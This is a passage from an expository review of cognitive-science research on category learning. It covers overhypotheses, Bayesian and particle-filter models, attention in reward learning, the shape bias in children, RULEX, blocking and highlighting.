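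Overhypotheses might also explain where dimensions come from, whereas ALCOVE has them built in. An abstract in the Society for Mathematical Psychology's *Categorization* describes REFRESH, an extension of Anderson's model that starts with no dimensions. It learns from many categories that clusters of objects tend to line up with particular dimensions. It then learns categories based on one dimension more easily than others, as people do.

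### Examples chosen by a teacher

The model of Kemp and colleagues also predicts how best to teach an overhypothesis. If a teacher can show 64 marbles from uniform bags, the learner finds out most about bags in general by seeing two marbles from each of 32 bags. Showing 32 marbles from each of two bags covers too few bags, and showing one marble from each of 64 bags gives no information about variation within a bag.

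A teacher can also choose examples that distinguish between possible rules for a single category. Suppose the teacher wants to convey "red" with two examples. Two red things drawn at random would have the same shape a quarter of the time. A good teacher would show a red ball and a red cube, because "red" is the only one of the three rules that fits both.

A learner who trusts the teacher can draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. If both examples are red balls, the teacher probably did not mean "red", because a red cube would have been a more useful second example. If the examples were chosen at random, two red balls would favour "red and round" over "red" by 16 to 1. Suppose instead that a teacher who means "red" would repeat a shape only one time in 20, and is equally likely to repeat any of the four shapes. The chance of two red balls under "red" is then 1 in 80, so the odds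 rise to 80 to 1. The same reasoning misleads the learner if the teacher was careless or had only red balls available.

### Are the priors chosen to fit the results?

Bayesian models can seem able to explain any result, because the modeller can give shape a high prior if people choose "round" and colour a high prior if they choose "red". Kemp and colleagues reply that hierarchical models like theirs learn these priors from data. The modeller still has to set the expected value of α before any data from the bags. But Kemp and colleagues used the same value in every simulation and found that the choice made little difference to the general pattern of predictions.

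This reply works well when researchers control or measure the earlier categories, but less well for adults in a laboratory, because nobody has a record of every category they have encountered. Modellers can also choose what to assume about how the examples were sampled. Before their last experiment, Hendrickson and colleagues set out Bayesian models in which extra examples widened the category, narrowed it or left it unchanged. The results could distinguish between these models, but any of the three outcomes would have been compatible with the Bayesian approach as a whole. The approach is easier to test by changing the order of examples, which affects people but should not matter to a learner who weighs fixed hypotheses about a stable world.

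### The cost of exact inference

Exact inference also requires an implausible amount of calculation. There are 65,536 ways to divide sixteen kinds of object into those that bring a reward and those that do not, and an exact learner would have to check every possible rule against every past example. Kemp and colleagues answer that their theory describes the problem people solve, not how the mind solves it. That protects the theory from the objection, but it also means the theory does not explain what people do on each trial.

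Radulescu and colleagues suggest a method that requires less computation, the *particle filter*. Each particle represents one hypothesis. After every example, the particle either keeps its hypothesis or switches to a newly sampled one. A switch is more likely if the example was improbable under the old hypothesis. With enough particles, the share representing each hypothesis approaches its exact posterior probability. Models with only one or a few particles can describe people's behaviour well.

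Suppose "red" and "round" each have a posterior probability of one half. An exact learner would remain undecided, but a learner with one particle holds one rule or the other. In a large group of one-particle learners, about half would choose a red cube and the other half would choose a blue ball, so the group's average would match Bayes' rule even though nobody was undecided. This could explain why people settle on one cue after a few examples, and why the gaze of Rehder and Hoffman's students changed suddenly, but not why most of them looked at nearly everything first.

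However, a learner with one particle keeps no record that the other rule fitted equally well, so it can rely on a spurious cue for as long as learners do in the theories based on prediction error.

### Attention and inference in learning from rewards

Research on how people learn to choose among objects with many features draws on both accounts. Gershman and Niv argue in *Learning latent structure* that people learn far faster than standard reinforcement-learning algorithms in such situations, partly because people use the structure of the task to simplify it. Niv, Daniel and colleagues propose in *Reinforcement learning in multidimensional environments relies on attention mechanisms* that the brain reduces the problem to the dimensions that matter for reward.

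Bayesian inference gives a reason to favour some cues even when a learner could attend to all of them. Dayan and Kakade, in *Explaining Away in Weight Space*, build on the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating quantities that may change. For each cue, the learner keeps an estimate of the reward it predicts and a variance σ², which measures uncertainty about that estimate. In the basic version, a prediction error changes the estimate for cue *i* by this share of the error:

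σ_i² / (Σ σ_j² + E)

where the sum covers the cues present and *E* is the variance of random noise in the reward. Suppose a familiar cue has a variance of 0.1, a new cue has 0.9, and *E* is 1. The estimate for the familiar cue then changes by 5% of the error and the estimate for the new one by 45%. If both cues are equally new, as with the red ball, they get equal shares.

People's attention seems to follow rational principles only roughly. In three mouse-tracking experiments reported by the Society for Mathematical Psychology, people looked more at information shared by a whole category when that information varied more, when they had less time, and when the category was larger, as an efficient learner should. But they spread their attention more evenly than the best strategy requires.

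Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, measured attention while 25 people learned from rewards. On each trial, people chose among three pictures, each combining a face, a landmark and a tool. In each game of 25 trials, one feature, such as a wrench, brought a reward 75% of the time, and the others did so 25% of the time. The researchers estimated attention from gaze and brain activity, then used these estimates in models of people's choices. In the best model, the value of a picture is

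V = Σ φ_d · v_d

where φ_d is the attention weight on dimension *d* and v_d is the learned value of the picture's feature on that dimension. After the outcome, each v_d changes by η · φ_d · δ, where η is the learning rate and δ is the prediction error. Attention therefore affects both choice and learning. This model predicted choices better than three others for 21 of the 25 people. The others limited attention's effect to choice or to learning, or gave every dimension equal weight.

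Learning also affected attention. People attended most to the dimension containing the feature with the highest learned value on 61% of all trials, and on 72% of trials when their attention was most concentrated.

This feedback can lead a person to favour one of two equally good cues. Suppose a person sees a red ball for the first time, with 0.8 of their attention on colour and 0.2 on shape. If the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the value of "red" rises from 0 to 0.4, while the value of "round" rises from 0 to only 0.1. If attention then moves further towards colour, the next reward widens the gap. A slight initial preference can become a strong one, whether or not the preferred cue is spurious.

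Leong and colleagues put measured attention into their models, so their results do not settle whether errors or hypotheses direct it. Radulescu and colleagues propose that a person's current hypothesis directs attention. Someone whose hypothesis is "red" attends only to colour, and someone whose hypothesis is "red and round" divides attention equally between colour and shape. Rewards then change the values of features, and these values influence which hypothesis the person tries next. In this proposal, "round" can still gain some value while a person is using the rule "red", which would make it easier to switch if "red" failed.

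*Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically in multi-dimensional probabilistic reward* describes a task that let people test their hypotheses more actively, by building objects from colours, shapes and textures. They could choose as many of the three features as they liked, and a computer filled in the rest at random. The chance of a reward ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on how many rewarding features the object had. Someone who suspected that red mattered could choose red and leave the shape to chance, which helped separate the effect of red from that of shape. People combined this kind of testing with gradual learning of each feature's value.

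People also differ in how much they learn about features they do not need. In two experiments, *Feature attention during learning and generalization* found that some people attended mainly to the features that helped them tell the options apart during training. Others learned which features usually occurred together in each category. If the feature that separated the options later proved spurious, people in the second group would already know something about the other features.

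## The view that people start with strong preferences

Some psychologists doubt that people start out neutral about which features matter. A neutral learner would have no reason to pick "red" over "round", whether it learned from prediction errors or by weighing hypotheses. They think people come to a new task with a short list of features worth trying, and that a few examples are enough only because the list is short. The usual candidates are an object's shape, any single dimension that could serve as a rule, and properties that make causal sense, such as what an object is for. In its strongest form, the view predicts that people will keep to this list even when a feature outside it is a better cue.

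### Shape against better cues

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, tested that prediction with objects nobody had seen before. Each picture showed 30 to 55 coloured patches arranged in five straight segments, and the arrangement of the segments was the object's shape. Each of the five categories had its own shape and a second identifying feature. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, one segment of a certain colour, a certain average patch size, or a single colour for the whole object.

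In each experiment, 25 people saw 300 training pictures for one second each, guessed each picture's category and then learned the right answer. After every 60 pictures they took a test without feedback. A quarter of the test pictures kept both features as in training. Another quarter combined the shape of one category with the second feature of another (a cue conflict). The rest had only the shape or only the second feature. An answer counted as correct if it matched the shape, or if it matched the second feature when the picture had no shape. Comparing scores across the kinds of picture shows which features a person relied on.

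| Feature used | Both features | Conflict | Shape only | Second feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| Second feature | high | low | low | high |
| Both | high | medium | high | high |
| Neither | low | low | low | low |

For comparison, Malhotra and colleagues built an ideal statistical learner with no preference for any feature. It estimates the probability of each value of a feature within a category as (N_k + 1) / (N + K), where N_k is the number of examples in the category with that value, N is the total number of examples in the category and K is the number of possible values. If there are five possible shapes and all 60 examples of a category have the same one, it gives that shape a probability of 61/65, or 0.94. It does the same for every other feature and multiplies the probabilities. It therefore learned both features in every experiment. On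 conflict pictures it usually gave the two features about equal weight, although a patch whose location predicted the category outweighed the shape.

People behaved quite differently. They scored between 70% and 89% on pictures with both features, but only 20% to 24% when the patch, the segment colour or the patch size was the only useful feature. Guessing would give 20%. The colour of the whole object was the only feature that people used about as much as shape. In that case, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. The average of the two groups resembled the statistical learner, although hardly anyone used both features.

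Malhotra and colleagues then made shape a worse cue. In one version, a fifth of the training pictures had no coherent shape, while the second feature identified the category every time. In another, no picture had a useful shape, and ten people tried to learn each second feature by itself.

| Second feature | Shape in all training pictures | Shape in 80% | Shape in none: score on the second feature |
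|---|---|---|---|
| Place and colour of one patch | relied on shape | relied on shape | 17% |
| Colour of one segment | relied on shape | relied on shape | 21% |
| Average patch size | relied on shape | relied on shape | 52% |
| Colour of the whole object | 12 of 25 relied on shape | 7 of 25 relied on shape | 99% |

In the middle column, people ignored a perfect cue in favour of an imperfect one, and nobody showed any sign of switching during training. They could still do fairly well, though, because someone who used shape alone could get 84% of the training pictures right: all of the 80% with a shape, and a fifth of the others by guessing.

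The last column shows that people could not learn the patch or the segment colour even without a shape to distract them, so their neglect of these features in the first two columns is poor evidence of a preference for shape. Their neglect of patch size is better evidence, because they could partly learn it without a shape but showed no sign of having learned it when a shape was available. Some of that difference may come from practice, since the groups without a shape saw 500 training pictures instead of 300.

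### Networks on the same task

Malhotra and colleagues gave the same pictures to ResNet50, a convolutional neural network (a type designed for images) that had already learned to name objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When both features were perfect cues, the network learned something about shape in three of the four experiments, but it did much better with the second feature. On conflict pictures, its answers matched the shape no more often than chance. When shape was present in only 80% of the pictures, the network relied almost entirely on the second feature. With no shape at all, it learned all four features, including the two that people failed to learn. Two other network designs showed the same pattern.

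Networks trained on ordinary photographs often rely on texture, so this one may never have learned to use shape. To check, Malhotra and colleagues repeated the test with a network pretrained on altered photographs that encourage the use of shape. This network was better at recognising the new categories by shape, but it also used the second feature, and it switched to that feature when it was the better cue. The same thing happened when the researchers froze 49 of the network's 50 layers, so that only the last could change.

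So the network lost the preference it had learned from one set of pictures as soon as it was trained on a new set that rewarded something else. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the human preference has a different source. This follows only if learned preferences are as easy to overturn in people as in networks, and the research on children gives some reason to doubt that.

### How children come to expect shape

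From about the age of two, children who hear a name for a new object usually extend it to other objects of the same shape, even if the colour and material differ. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) propose in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* that children learn to do this in four steps. They first learn names for particular things, such as one ball and one cup. They then notice that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped. Because most of their early nouns work this way, they next conclude that things with the same name generally share a shape. Finally, this leads them to attend to shape whenever they hear a new name, so they learn names faster. The conclusion they reach in the third step is an overhypothesis of the kind Kemp and colleagues modelled.

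Smith, Jones and colleagues tested the proposal on children of 17 months, who were too young to consistently extend names to objects of the same shape. Once a week for seven weeks, eight children played with pairs of objects that had names such as "zup" and "dax". The two objects in a pair had the same shape but differed in everything else. Another eight children had no training. Afterwards, an experimenter named a new object and asked each child to find another one among three objects, which matched it in shape, colour and texture respectively. The trained children chose the object with the same shape 70% of the time and the untrained children 34%, where chance is 33%. According to their parents, the trained children also learned 41 new object names over eight weeks, compared with 14 for the untrained children. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

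A second experiment with 24 children tested which part of the training mattered. Children who had the original training again chose the same shape for new names, 65% of the time. Children who played with the same pairs but never heard names for them chose by shape 32% of the time, and those who heard the names applied to pairs that matched in colour or texture did so 34% of the time. The children therefore had to hear names that followed the grouping by shape, not just see things grouped that way.

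The groups were small, but other evidence also connects the preference with vocabulary. *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects* (2022) reports that children whose vocabularies lack the usual structure do not show the preference for shape. None of this explains how children come to see shape as a separate property. Smith, Jones and colleagues leave open whether learning names builds on that ability or helps to create it. Others see attention to shape as part of a broader growth in children's concepts. Smith, Colunga and Yoshida complain in *Knowledge as Process* that it is hard to decide between the explanations by experiment.

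### Trying one rule at a time

Shape cannot be people's only starting preference, because they also learn categories in which every object has the same shape. For these categories, researchers most often find a preference for rules about a single dimension. In *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994) proposed a model called RULEX, in which people form simple rules and memorise the occasional exception.

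Navarro (2005) describes this search in *Analyzing the RULEX Model of Category Learning*. The learner picks one dimension, favouring eye-catching ones, and forms a rule that fits the latest example, such as "red things bring rewards". After a single error, the learner discards the rule and tries another dimension. If every dimension fails, the learner looks for an imperfect one-dimensional rule that is right often enough, or a rule that combines two dimensions. Once a rule has proved good enough, the learner starts to memorise the objects that break it. The more exceptions the learner already remembers, the less likely they are to store another.

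Suppose a rule is right for *k* out of *n* objects, and the objects appear at random. During the first stage of the search, the probability that the rule fails for the first time on trial *t* is

(k/n)^(t−1) · (n − k)/n

A rule that is right for six objects out of eight lasts four trials on average before it fails. If a learner sees only red balls and blue cubes, "red" and "round" are both right every time, so RULEX keeps whichever it tries first. If colour is twice as eye-catching as shape, two-thirds of learners will end up with "red" and one-third with "round". None will consider "red and round", because the search stops once a single-feature rule keeps working. RULEX can therefore explain why people settle on one cue, but not why one cue is more eye-catching than another, which has to come from outside the model.

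Palmeri and Nosofsky (1993), in *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*, compared RULEX with ALCOVE, the model that learns attention from errors. They trained 227 students to sort nine drawings of rockets, which varied in the shape of the wing, nose, porthole and tail. No single feature sorted all nine correctly, but two features each sorted seven correctly. The students then sorted seven new rockets, which they could do in 128 ways.

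Both models predicted the average answers almost perfectly, accounting for about 99% of the variance, but they differed in how well they predicted individual answers. Three patterns stood out among the better learners. Two exactly matched the answers given by following one of the two seven-out-of-nine rules, and the third fitted similarity to remembered rockets. RULEX predicted the first two and badly underestimated the third, while ALCOVE did the opposite. Across all the patterns, RULEX accounted for 68% of the variance and ALCOVE for 51%. Some students said afterwards that they had used simple rules, and others that they had memorised the rockets. One-dimensional rules are thus a common strategy but not a universal one. Remembered examples can influence even people who know a perfect rule, according to work described in *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017).

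The speed of learning is also evidence that people use rules. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) aligned people's records at the moment each person mastered a one-dimensional task, instead of averaging everyone from the first trial. People were right about 55% of the time before that moment and about 96% of the time after it, and the change happened within six trials. Simulations showed that the alignment had not created the jump. ALCOVE could not reproduce the jump with any of the 8,960 combinations of settings that Smith and Ell tried, because it changes its weights gradually. A model with a separate system for rules also failed, probably for the same reason. RULEX predicts sudden improvement because a learner gets much better as soon as they try the right rule.

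### Pigeons, monkeys and people

If the preference for one-dimensional rules came from the tasks themselves, other animals should share it. *Categorization: The View from Animal Cognition* (Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments that compared how different species learned to categorize circles filled with bars of varying width and tilt. In one task, a single dimension separated the categories. The other task used the same categories rotated by 45 degrees in the space of width and tilt, so learners had to use both dimensions. The two tasks are equally hard for any learner that responds to the circles as wholes.

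People learned the one-dimensional task much more easily than the other task. Pigeons learned both tasks at the same speed and to the same level, which fits Castro and colleagues' finding that pigeons spread their attention over several features. Macaques performed more like people. In the first 600 trials of their second task, they chose correctly 90% of the time if that task was one-dimensional and 67% if it was not. Since macaques have no language, a preference for single dimensions cannot depend on putting rules into words.

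People can do more with a learned rule than macaques can. Both applied the one-dimensional rule to circles from a new range of widths and tilts without difficulty when they got feedback after every trial. When feedback came only at the end of a block, people still applied the rule to new circles, but early results suggested that macaques were much worse at this.

*Comparing rapid rule-learning strategies in humans and monkeys* (Goudar, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how fast people and macaques find such rules. On each trial, the learner chose among four objects that differed in colour, shape and pattern. One feature out of twelve, such as red, was correct, and it changed without warning once the learner had mastered it. People needed about 6 trials to find each new rule, while well-trained macaques needed about 28, or 21 after a correction for the stricter standard they had to meet.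 The macaques stuck to the old rule for longer, made more random choices and took less notice of negative feedback.

People learned faster than the simplest version of rule testing predicts. Goudar and colleagues simulated a learner that considers one feature at a time, keeps it after a success and drops it after a failure. It needed 13 trials on average, more than twice as many as people. Their analysis of people's choices suggests that people were faster because they often considered more than one feature at once and used the outcome of choosing one feature to judge another. A short list of candidate features fits these results better than a single candidate does.

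### Knowing what an object is for

Background knowledge can add a feature to the list or remove one, as it did with body weight in the tribe study that Kemp and colleagues modelled. Causal knowledge can also matter more than appearance. For example, slippers shaped like rabbits are still slippers. Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues note in *Beyond the Shape of Things* (2021) that adults who know what an object does put its function before its shape. Two- and three-year-olds do the same only if someone demonstrates and explains the function, or if they can handle the object themselves.

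Infants can use function to extend names, so it is not too difficult an idea for them. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues tested this by adapting the shape training for function. Twelve 17-month-old infants learned, for example, that a "kiv" is something that cuts Play-Doh, after being shown two kivs with different shapes and colours. After seven weeks, these infants extended completely new names by function 58% of the time. Twelve infants who had only played with the same objects did so 40% of the time, which was not reliably above the chance level of 33%. The researchers think shape normally comes first because it is visible at a glance.

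The trained infants did not end up with larger vocabularies than the other group. This kind of training also doesn't work for every preference. An earlier team used very similar training to try to teach children aged 15 to 20 months to extend names by material, and failed. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues suggest that infants acquire only preferences that their everyday experience supports, and few of the things they encounter are named by material.

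### A learned preference or a limited capacity

These studies of children raise an objection to the whole view. If experience produces the preferences, they may just be the priors of the Bayesian account, and we still need to explain how people learned them. Malhotra and colleagues accept that a lifetime among objects sorted by shape may have influenced their participants' choices. Their statistical learner had no such history, so its results cannot show what a learner with a strong prior would have done. An adult who has met thousands of categories based on shape has little reason to stop expecting shape to matter after meeting five unusual ones.

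Alternatively, people may use shape because other features are too demanding. Telling people which feature matters can help separate the two explanations, because it should correct a mistaken expectation but would not enlarge anyone's memory. Malhotra and colleagues tried this with new groups of ten people and pictures in which shape was no help. They described the feature, highlighted it in two examples, showed each picture for three seconds instead of one, and offered a larger bonus. People still could not learn the patch or the segment colour. People in a pilot study could remember and point to the place of a single patch quite accurately, so poor eyesight was not the reason.

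A rough calculation suggests that the difficulty may lie in remembering the possible answers. The segments came in 20 colours, five of which each identified a category. The first picture of a category leaves five candidate colours. Each wrong one has about a 24% chance of appearing again in the next picture of that category, so only about one wrong candidate remains after two pictures. Someone with a perfect memory would usually have the answer after three or four. But they would have to remember up to 25 pairings of colour and category while pictures from all five categories appeared in random order.

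Limited memory does not easily explain why people prefer one-dimensional rules. If people used such rules only to save effort, young children should be especially good at them. Rabi and Minda (2014), in *Rule-Based Category Learning in Children*, gave a one-dimensional task to 99 children aged 4 to 11 and to 56 adults. The youngest children did worst, and children with better working memory and self-control did better. Children who found the rule applied it as well as adults did. Finding a simple rule evidently takes some mental capacity, because the learner has to remember which rules have failed and resist going back to them.

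Adults can also relax the preference. In *The Role of Attention in Category Representation*, Gao, Turner and Sloutsky (2024) taught people categories with one perfectly reliable feature and several less reliable ones. After training that emphasised the reliable feature, people classified by it alone and remembered the others less well. After training that emphasised all the features, they remembered all of them well. People were therefore able to take in the less reliable features, even though they neglected them after the first kind of training.

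Both explanations probably hold, for different features. The neglect of patch size looks like a preference, because people could learn about size when there was no shape to use. But the failure with segment colours looks like a limit, because people still failed after direct instruction. A further experiment could test this by leaving earlier pictures on the screen, sorted by category, without telling people what to look for. They should discover the segment colours if memory was the obstacle, and keep missing them if it never occurs to them to consider such a feature.

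## What blocking and highlighting show

A learner who sees only red balls encounters color and shape together from the start. But if a learner already knows about one cue when the other appears, the order of the examples can determine which cue they rely on. The rival accounts make different predictions about such cases. Most of the experiments randomly assign cues to roles for each person, so people's existing preferences cannot explain the results for a whole group.

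### Blocking and the Rescorla-Wagner rule

Leon Kamin discovered blocking in the 1960s, in experiments with rats. He first paired a white noise with an electric shock, then added a light to the noise and gave the same shock. Afterwards, the rats reacted little to the light, although a shock had followed it every time. *Selectivity in associative learning* (Boddez, Haesen and colleagues, 2014) lists later demonstrations of blocking in snails, honeybees, goldfish and people.

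In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains this result. Each cue *i* has a strength V_i, which changes on every trial where the cue is present:

ΔV_i = α · (λ − Σ V_j)

Here λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, the sum covers all the cues present, and α is the learning rate. The full rule gives each cue its own rate, which is higher for cues that stand out. The expression in brackets is the prediction error. All the cues present share this error, so if one cue already predicts the outcome, the error is small and the learner learns little about the others.

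Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and cue A appears alone, followed by the outcome. The error on the first trial is 1, so A's strength rises to 0.2. The next error is 0.8, which brings A to 0.36. After ten trials, A's strength is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. Cue B then appears with A. The remaining error is 0.11, and the two cues rise equally until their strengths add up to 1, so B ends near 0.05. If A and B had appeared together from the start, each would have ended at 0.50.

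| Trials with A alone | A's strength when B first appears | A's final strength | B's final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The calculation is the same whichever cue is spurious. If a learner knows that round things bring a reward before any red ones appear, "red" ends at 0.05, and the learner will expect almost nothing from a red cube. If the learner learned about "red" first, "round" ends at 0.05, and the learner will pass over a blue ball. Blocking therefore keeps the learner from relying on a spurious cue only if the learner has already learned the valid one, and it has the opposite effect if the spurious cue was learned first.

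Under this rule, a learner that has picked up the wrong cue can recover once it sees cases that separate the cues. Each unrewarded red cube cuts the strength of "red" by a fifth. The learner's prediction for the next red ball then falls short of the reward, so "round" can gain strength. Whether people recover as easily depends on why they show blocking.

### Three explanations of blocking in people

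*Highlighting* (Kruschke, 2009) describes the usual experiment with people. Participants first learn that cue A leads to outcome 1. They then learn that A and B together lead to outcome 1, and that two new cues, C and D, together lead to outcome 2. When they later see B with D, they tend to choose outcome 2, even though B was always followed by outcome 1 and D was always followed by outcome 2.

One explanation, from the Rescorla-Wagner rule, is that B came with too little prediction error to become a strong cue. Another is that people learned to ignore B because it distracted them from a cue that already worked. If B later predicts something new, the Rescorla-Wagner rule implies that people should learn this as easily as they would with any other weak cue. If they have learned to ignore B, they should learn it more slowly, as they did in Kruschke's experiments.

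Eye tracking also supports learned inattention. Boddez and colleagues report that people spend less time looking at blocked cues, and that this time falls as training goes on. In an experiment that Kruschke describes, people who showed more blocking in their choices also tended to show more blocking in their gaze and more highlighting. EXIT reproduces this link between blocking and highlighting when its attention settings vary between simulated people, but not when only its learning rate for associations varies.

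Eye-catching cues are harder to block. In one experiment, the cues were colours in an array of dots, and students chose among three outcomes. Students who saw the blocked colour alone chose its outcome 22% of the time when all the cues had equally dense dots, and 70% of the time when its dots were about four times denser. A higher learning rate for the dense colour would explain little of this difference. In the example above, a rate four times A's would give B four-fifths of the remaining error, which is still only 0.09.

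The colour that students had learned first also lost some of its influence. When it appeared alone, students answered correctly 96% of the time in the group with equal dots but only 66% in the other group. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a cue loses strength only when the cues present together predict more than actually happens, which should not have occurred here. The dense dots could have caused the loss by drawing attention away from the first colour. However, the score for another early colour also fell, from 87% to 63%, although students never saw it with a colour that had dense dots. Some of the loss may therefore be ordinary interference with earlier learning.

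The third explanation is that people reason their way to blocking. Suppose a patient gets a mild stomach ache after eating eggs, and the same mild ache after eating eggs with peas. If two harmful foods would cause a worse ache together, the peas must be harmless. This conclusion assumes that effects add up. In experiments that Boddez and colleagues review, blocking was strengthened by information supporting this assumption and weakened by information against it. Blocking was also stronger when the outcome could have been more severe than it was. If eggs alone already caused the worst possible ache, a second harmful food couldn't make it worse, so the patient couldn't tell whether the peas were harmful.

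The Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't include beliefs like these. Blocking also became weaker when people did a second task at the same time, which suggests that blocking takes effort. That effort could be reasoning, but it could also be deliberate attention. Some experiments found blocking when people judged causes but not when they judged predictions, while others found that the cover story made no difference.

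This kind of reasoning would not help much with the red balls. The reward either comes or doesn't, so a second cause cannot make it larger, just as a second cause cannot worsen a stomach ache that is already as bad as possible. Someone who knows that round things bring the reward therefore cannot tell from a rewarded red ball whether redness brings it too, and should stay undecided.

In *Can We Set Aside Previous Experience in a Familiar Causal Scenario?*, Greenaway and Livesey (2020) found that reasoning can control what people judge without controlling what they remember. They asked 124 students to play an allergist whose patient ate meals of two foods. Some meals combined a food that people moderately associate with allergies and one they strongly associate with them. Others combined a moderately associated food and one that seemed harmless. The researchers told half of the students to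 use what they knew about allergies and the other half to ignore it.

Students could set their knowledge aside when they rated which foods caused a reaction. But both groups were worse at remembering which reaction had followed a moderately allergenic food if that food had appeared with a strongly allergenic one. Reasoning does not explain this difference in memory. Prediction error doesn't explain it well either. A reaction that was untypical of the strongly allergenic food should have been more surprising and left more to learn, but it hardly mattered whether the reaction was typical. Greenaway and Livesey think the strongly allergenic foods probably drew attention away from the foods paired with them. Their experiment is only an analogue of blocking, since everyday knowledge took the place of the first training phase.

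Blocking in people therefore probably has more than one cause. If inattention is one of them, learning a spurious cue first does more harm than the Rescorla-Wagner rule implies, because once that cue starts to fail, the learner has to overcome a habit of ignoring the valid one.

### Backward blocking

*Backward blocking* reverses the two training phases. People first see A and B together with the outcome, then A alone with the outcome. They often then judge that B matters less, even though they have not seen it again. A learner could discount a spurious cue after the fact in the same way. For example, someone who has seen several rewarded red balls and then sees a rewarded blue one can conclude that "red" probably never mattered.

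The original Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this effect because it updates the associative strengths only of cues that are present. Attention does not obviously explain it either, since neither cue has an advantage in the first phase. Later versions can also update an absent cue when another cue brings it to mind.

Bayesian models produce backward blocking without any such addition. The Kalman filter, for example, keeps an estimate and a variance for each cue. If A and B both start with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 1, and random noise in the outcome also has a variance of 1, then one trial with both cues and an outcome of 1 raises each estimate to 0.33. The filter also records that the two estimates now depend on each other. The trial gave information only about the sum of the two cues' strengths, so if A is stronger than estimated, B is probably weaker. When A then appears alone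 with the same outcome, A's estimate rises to 0.60 and B's falls to 0.20.

*Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* (Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) tested for both kinds of blocking in people who were not told to learn anything. On each trial, participants saw one picture and then another, and quickly decided whether the second showed something electronic. The first picture predicted the second, and people responded faster when the expected picture appeared, which showed they had learned the pattern. The preregistered experiments found backward blocking but no forward blocking. In the first experiment, with 50 participants, the cue that should have been blocked even sped up responses more than the control cue did. However, people had seen that cue's outcome throughout training and the control cue's outcome only in the second phase, so the comparison was not perfectly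 even.

Other researchers have also failed to find forward blocking in incidental learning. Nazlı and colleagues cite visual search experiments that found none, and two further experiments that found it only for material people had learned on purpose. This suggests that forward blocking in people depends partly on deliberate reasoning or attention. But backward blocking without forward blocking is hard for every account to explain. The original Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts forward blocking without backward blocking, and the Kalman filter predicts both. Deliberate reasoning doesn't easily explain backward blocking either, because it should play little part when people aren't trying to learn, and eight-month-old infants also revise what they have learned about absent cues.

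### Highlighting

In highlighting, two outcomes share a cue. Suppose a medical student first learns that patients with a fever and a cough have flu, and later that patients with a fever and a rash have measles. People tend to choose flu for a fever alone and measles for a cough together with a rash, even though neither should favor one disease over the other if they have seen equally many cases of each.

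Kruschke's "canonical" experiment made the two outcomes equally frequent overall. The cues were ordinary words such as "ocean" and "tulip", and the outcomes were keys to press. Each of the two sets of cues had the structure of the disease example. People first saw only the early pairs, which correspond to fever with cough. Kruschke then added the late pairs, showing them a third as often as the early ones, and finally reversed the proportions. By the end of training, people had seen each pair 50 times. Of 72 participants, 64 learned the pairs well enough for Kruschke to analyse their answers.

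| Cues shown in the test | Chose the early outcome | Chose the late outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cue ("fever") | 63.7% | 26.2% |
| Both distinctive cues ("cough" and "rash") | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| Distinctive cues from different sets | 29.3% | 59.8% |
| Early distinctive cue alone ("cough") | 85.9% | 5.1% |
| Late distinctive cue alone ("rash") | 3.9% | 87.5% |

The remaining answers were keys that belonged to neither cue's pair. Excluding these, people chose the early outcome 71% of the time for the shared cue. For the pair of distinctive cues, they chose the late outcome 62% of the time, or 67% when the cues came from different sets. A general preference for either early or late outcomes would explain only one of these two results.

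Highlighting also appears when people make no predictions during training. In one experiment, people browsed 20 catalogue pages that listed the features and quality of whitewater rafts, and later judged new rafts in the same lopsided way. In another, people learned that Fred was honest and conventional, then that Jack was honest and materialistic. "Conventional" and "materialistic" were equally negative, yet people rated Fred as more likeable. They seem to have associated honesty with Fred and materialism with Jack. Because they were rating the men rather than guessing a name from a new pair of traits, the lopsidedness must already have been in what they had learned.

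### Why equal evidence should lead to equal answers

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts no highlighting once people have learned both pairs well. To predict flu correctly, the strengths of fever and cough must add up to 1, and those of fever and rash to 0. Every trial pairs fever with either cough or rash, and the rule changes the strengths of both symptoms present by the same amount. If all strengths start at zero, fever's strength always equals the sum of the other two, and only one set of strengths meets all three conditions.

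| Symptom | Strength for flu | Strength for measles |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cough | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Rash | −0.33 | 0.67 |

Fever alone predicts each disease at 0.33, and so do cough and rash together. Which disease came first doesn't matter, as long as the learner keeps seeing both.

Many Bayesian models fail for the simpler reason that they ignore the order of the cases. They treat every case as equally good evidence about an unchanging world, so they multiply the cases' separate probabilities to get the probability of all the cases under a hypothesis, and the result is the same in any order. After 50 cases of each disease, such a model assigns each hypothesis the same probability whichever disease came first.

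A Bayesian model can give recent cases more weight by assuming that the world changes. The Kalman filter can do this, but Kruschke notes that its published versions still do not produce highlighting. Some rough approximations to the filter do reproduce the basic pattern. If people use similar shortcuts because exact inference is too demanding, highlighting could be a by-product of those shortcuts. Kruschke objects that highlighting occurs in easy tasks that people have learned almost perfectly.

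### Attention shifts and locally Bayesian learning

EXIT produces highlighting because it rapidly shifts attention from fever to rash, so measles becomes associated mostly with rash. Flu stays associated with both fever and cough.

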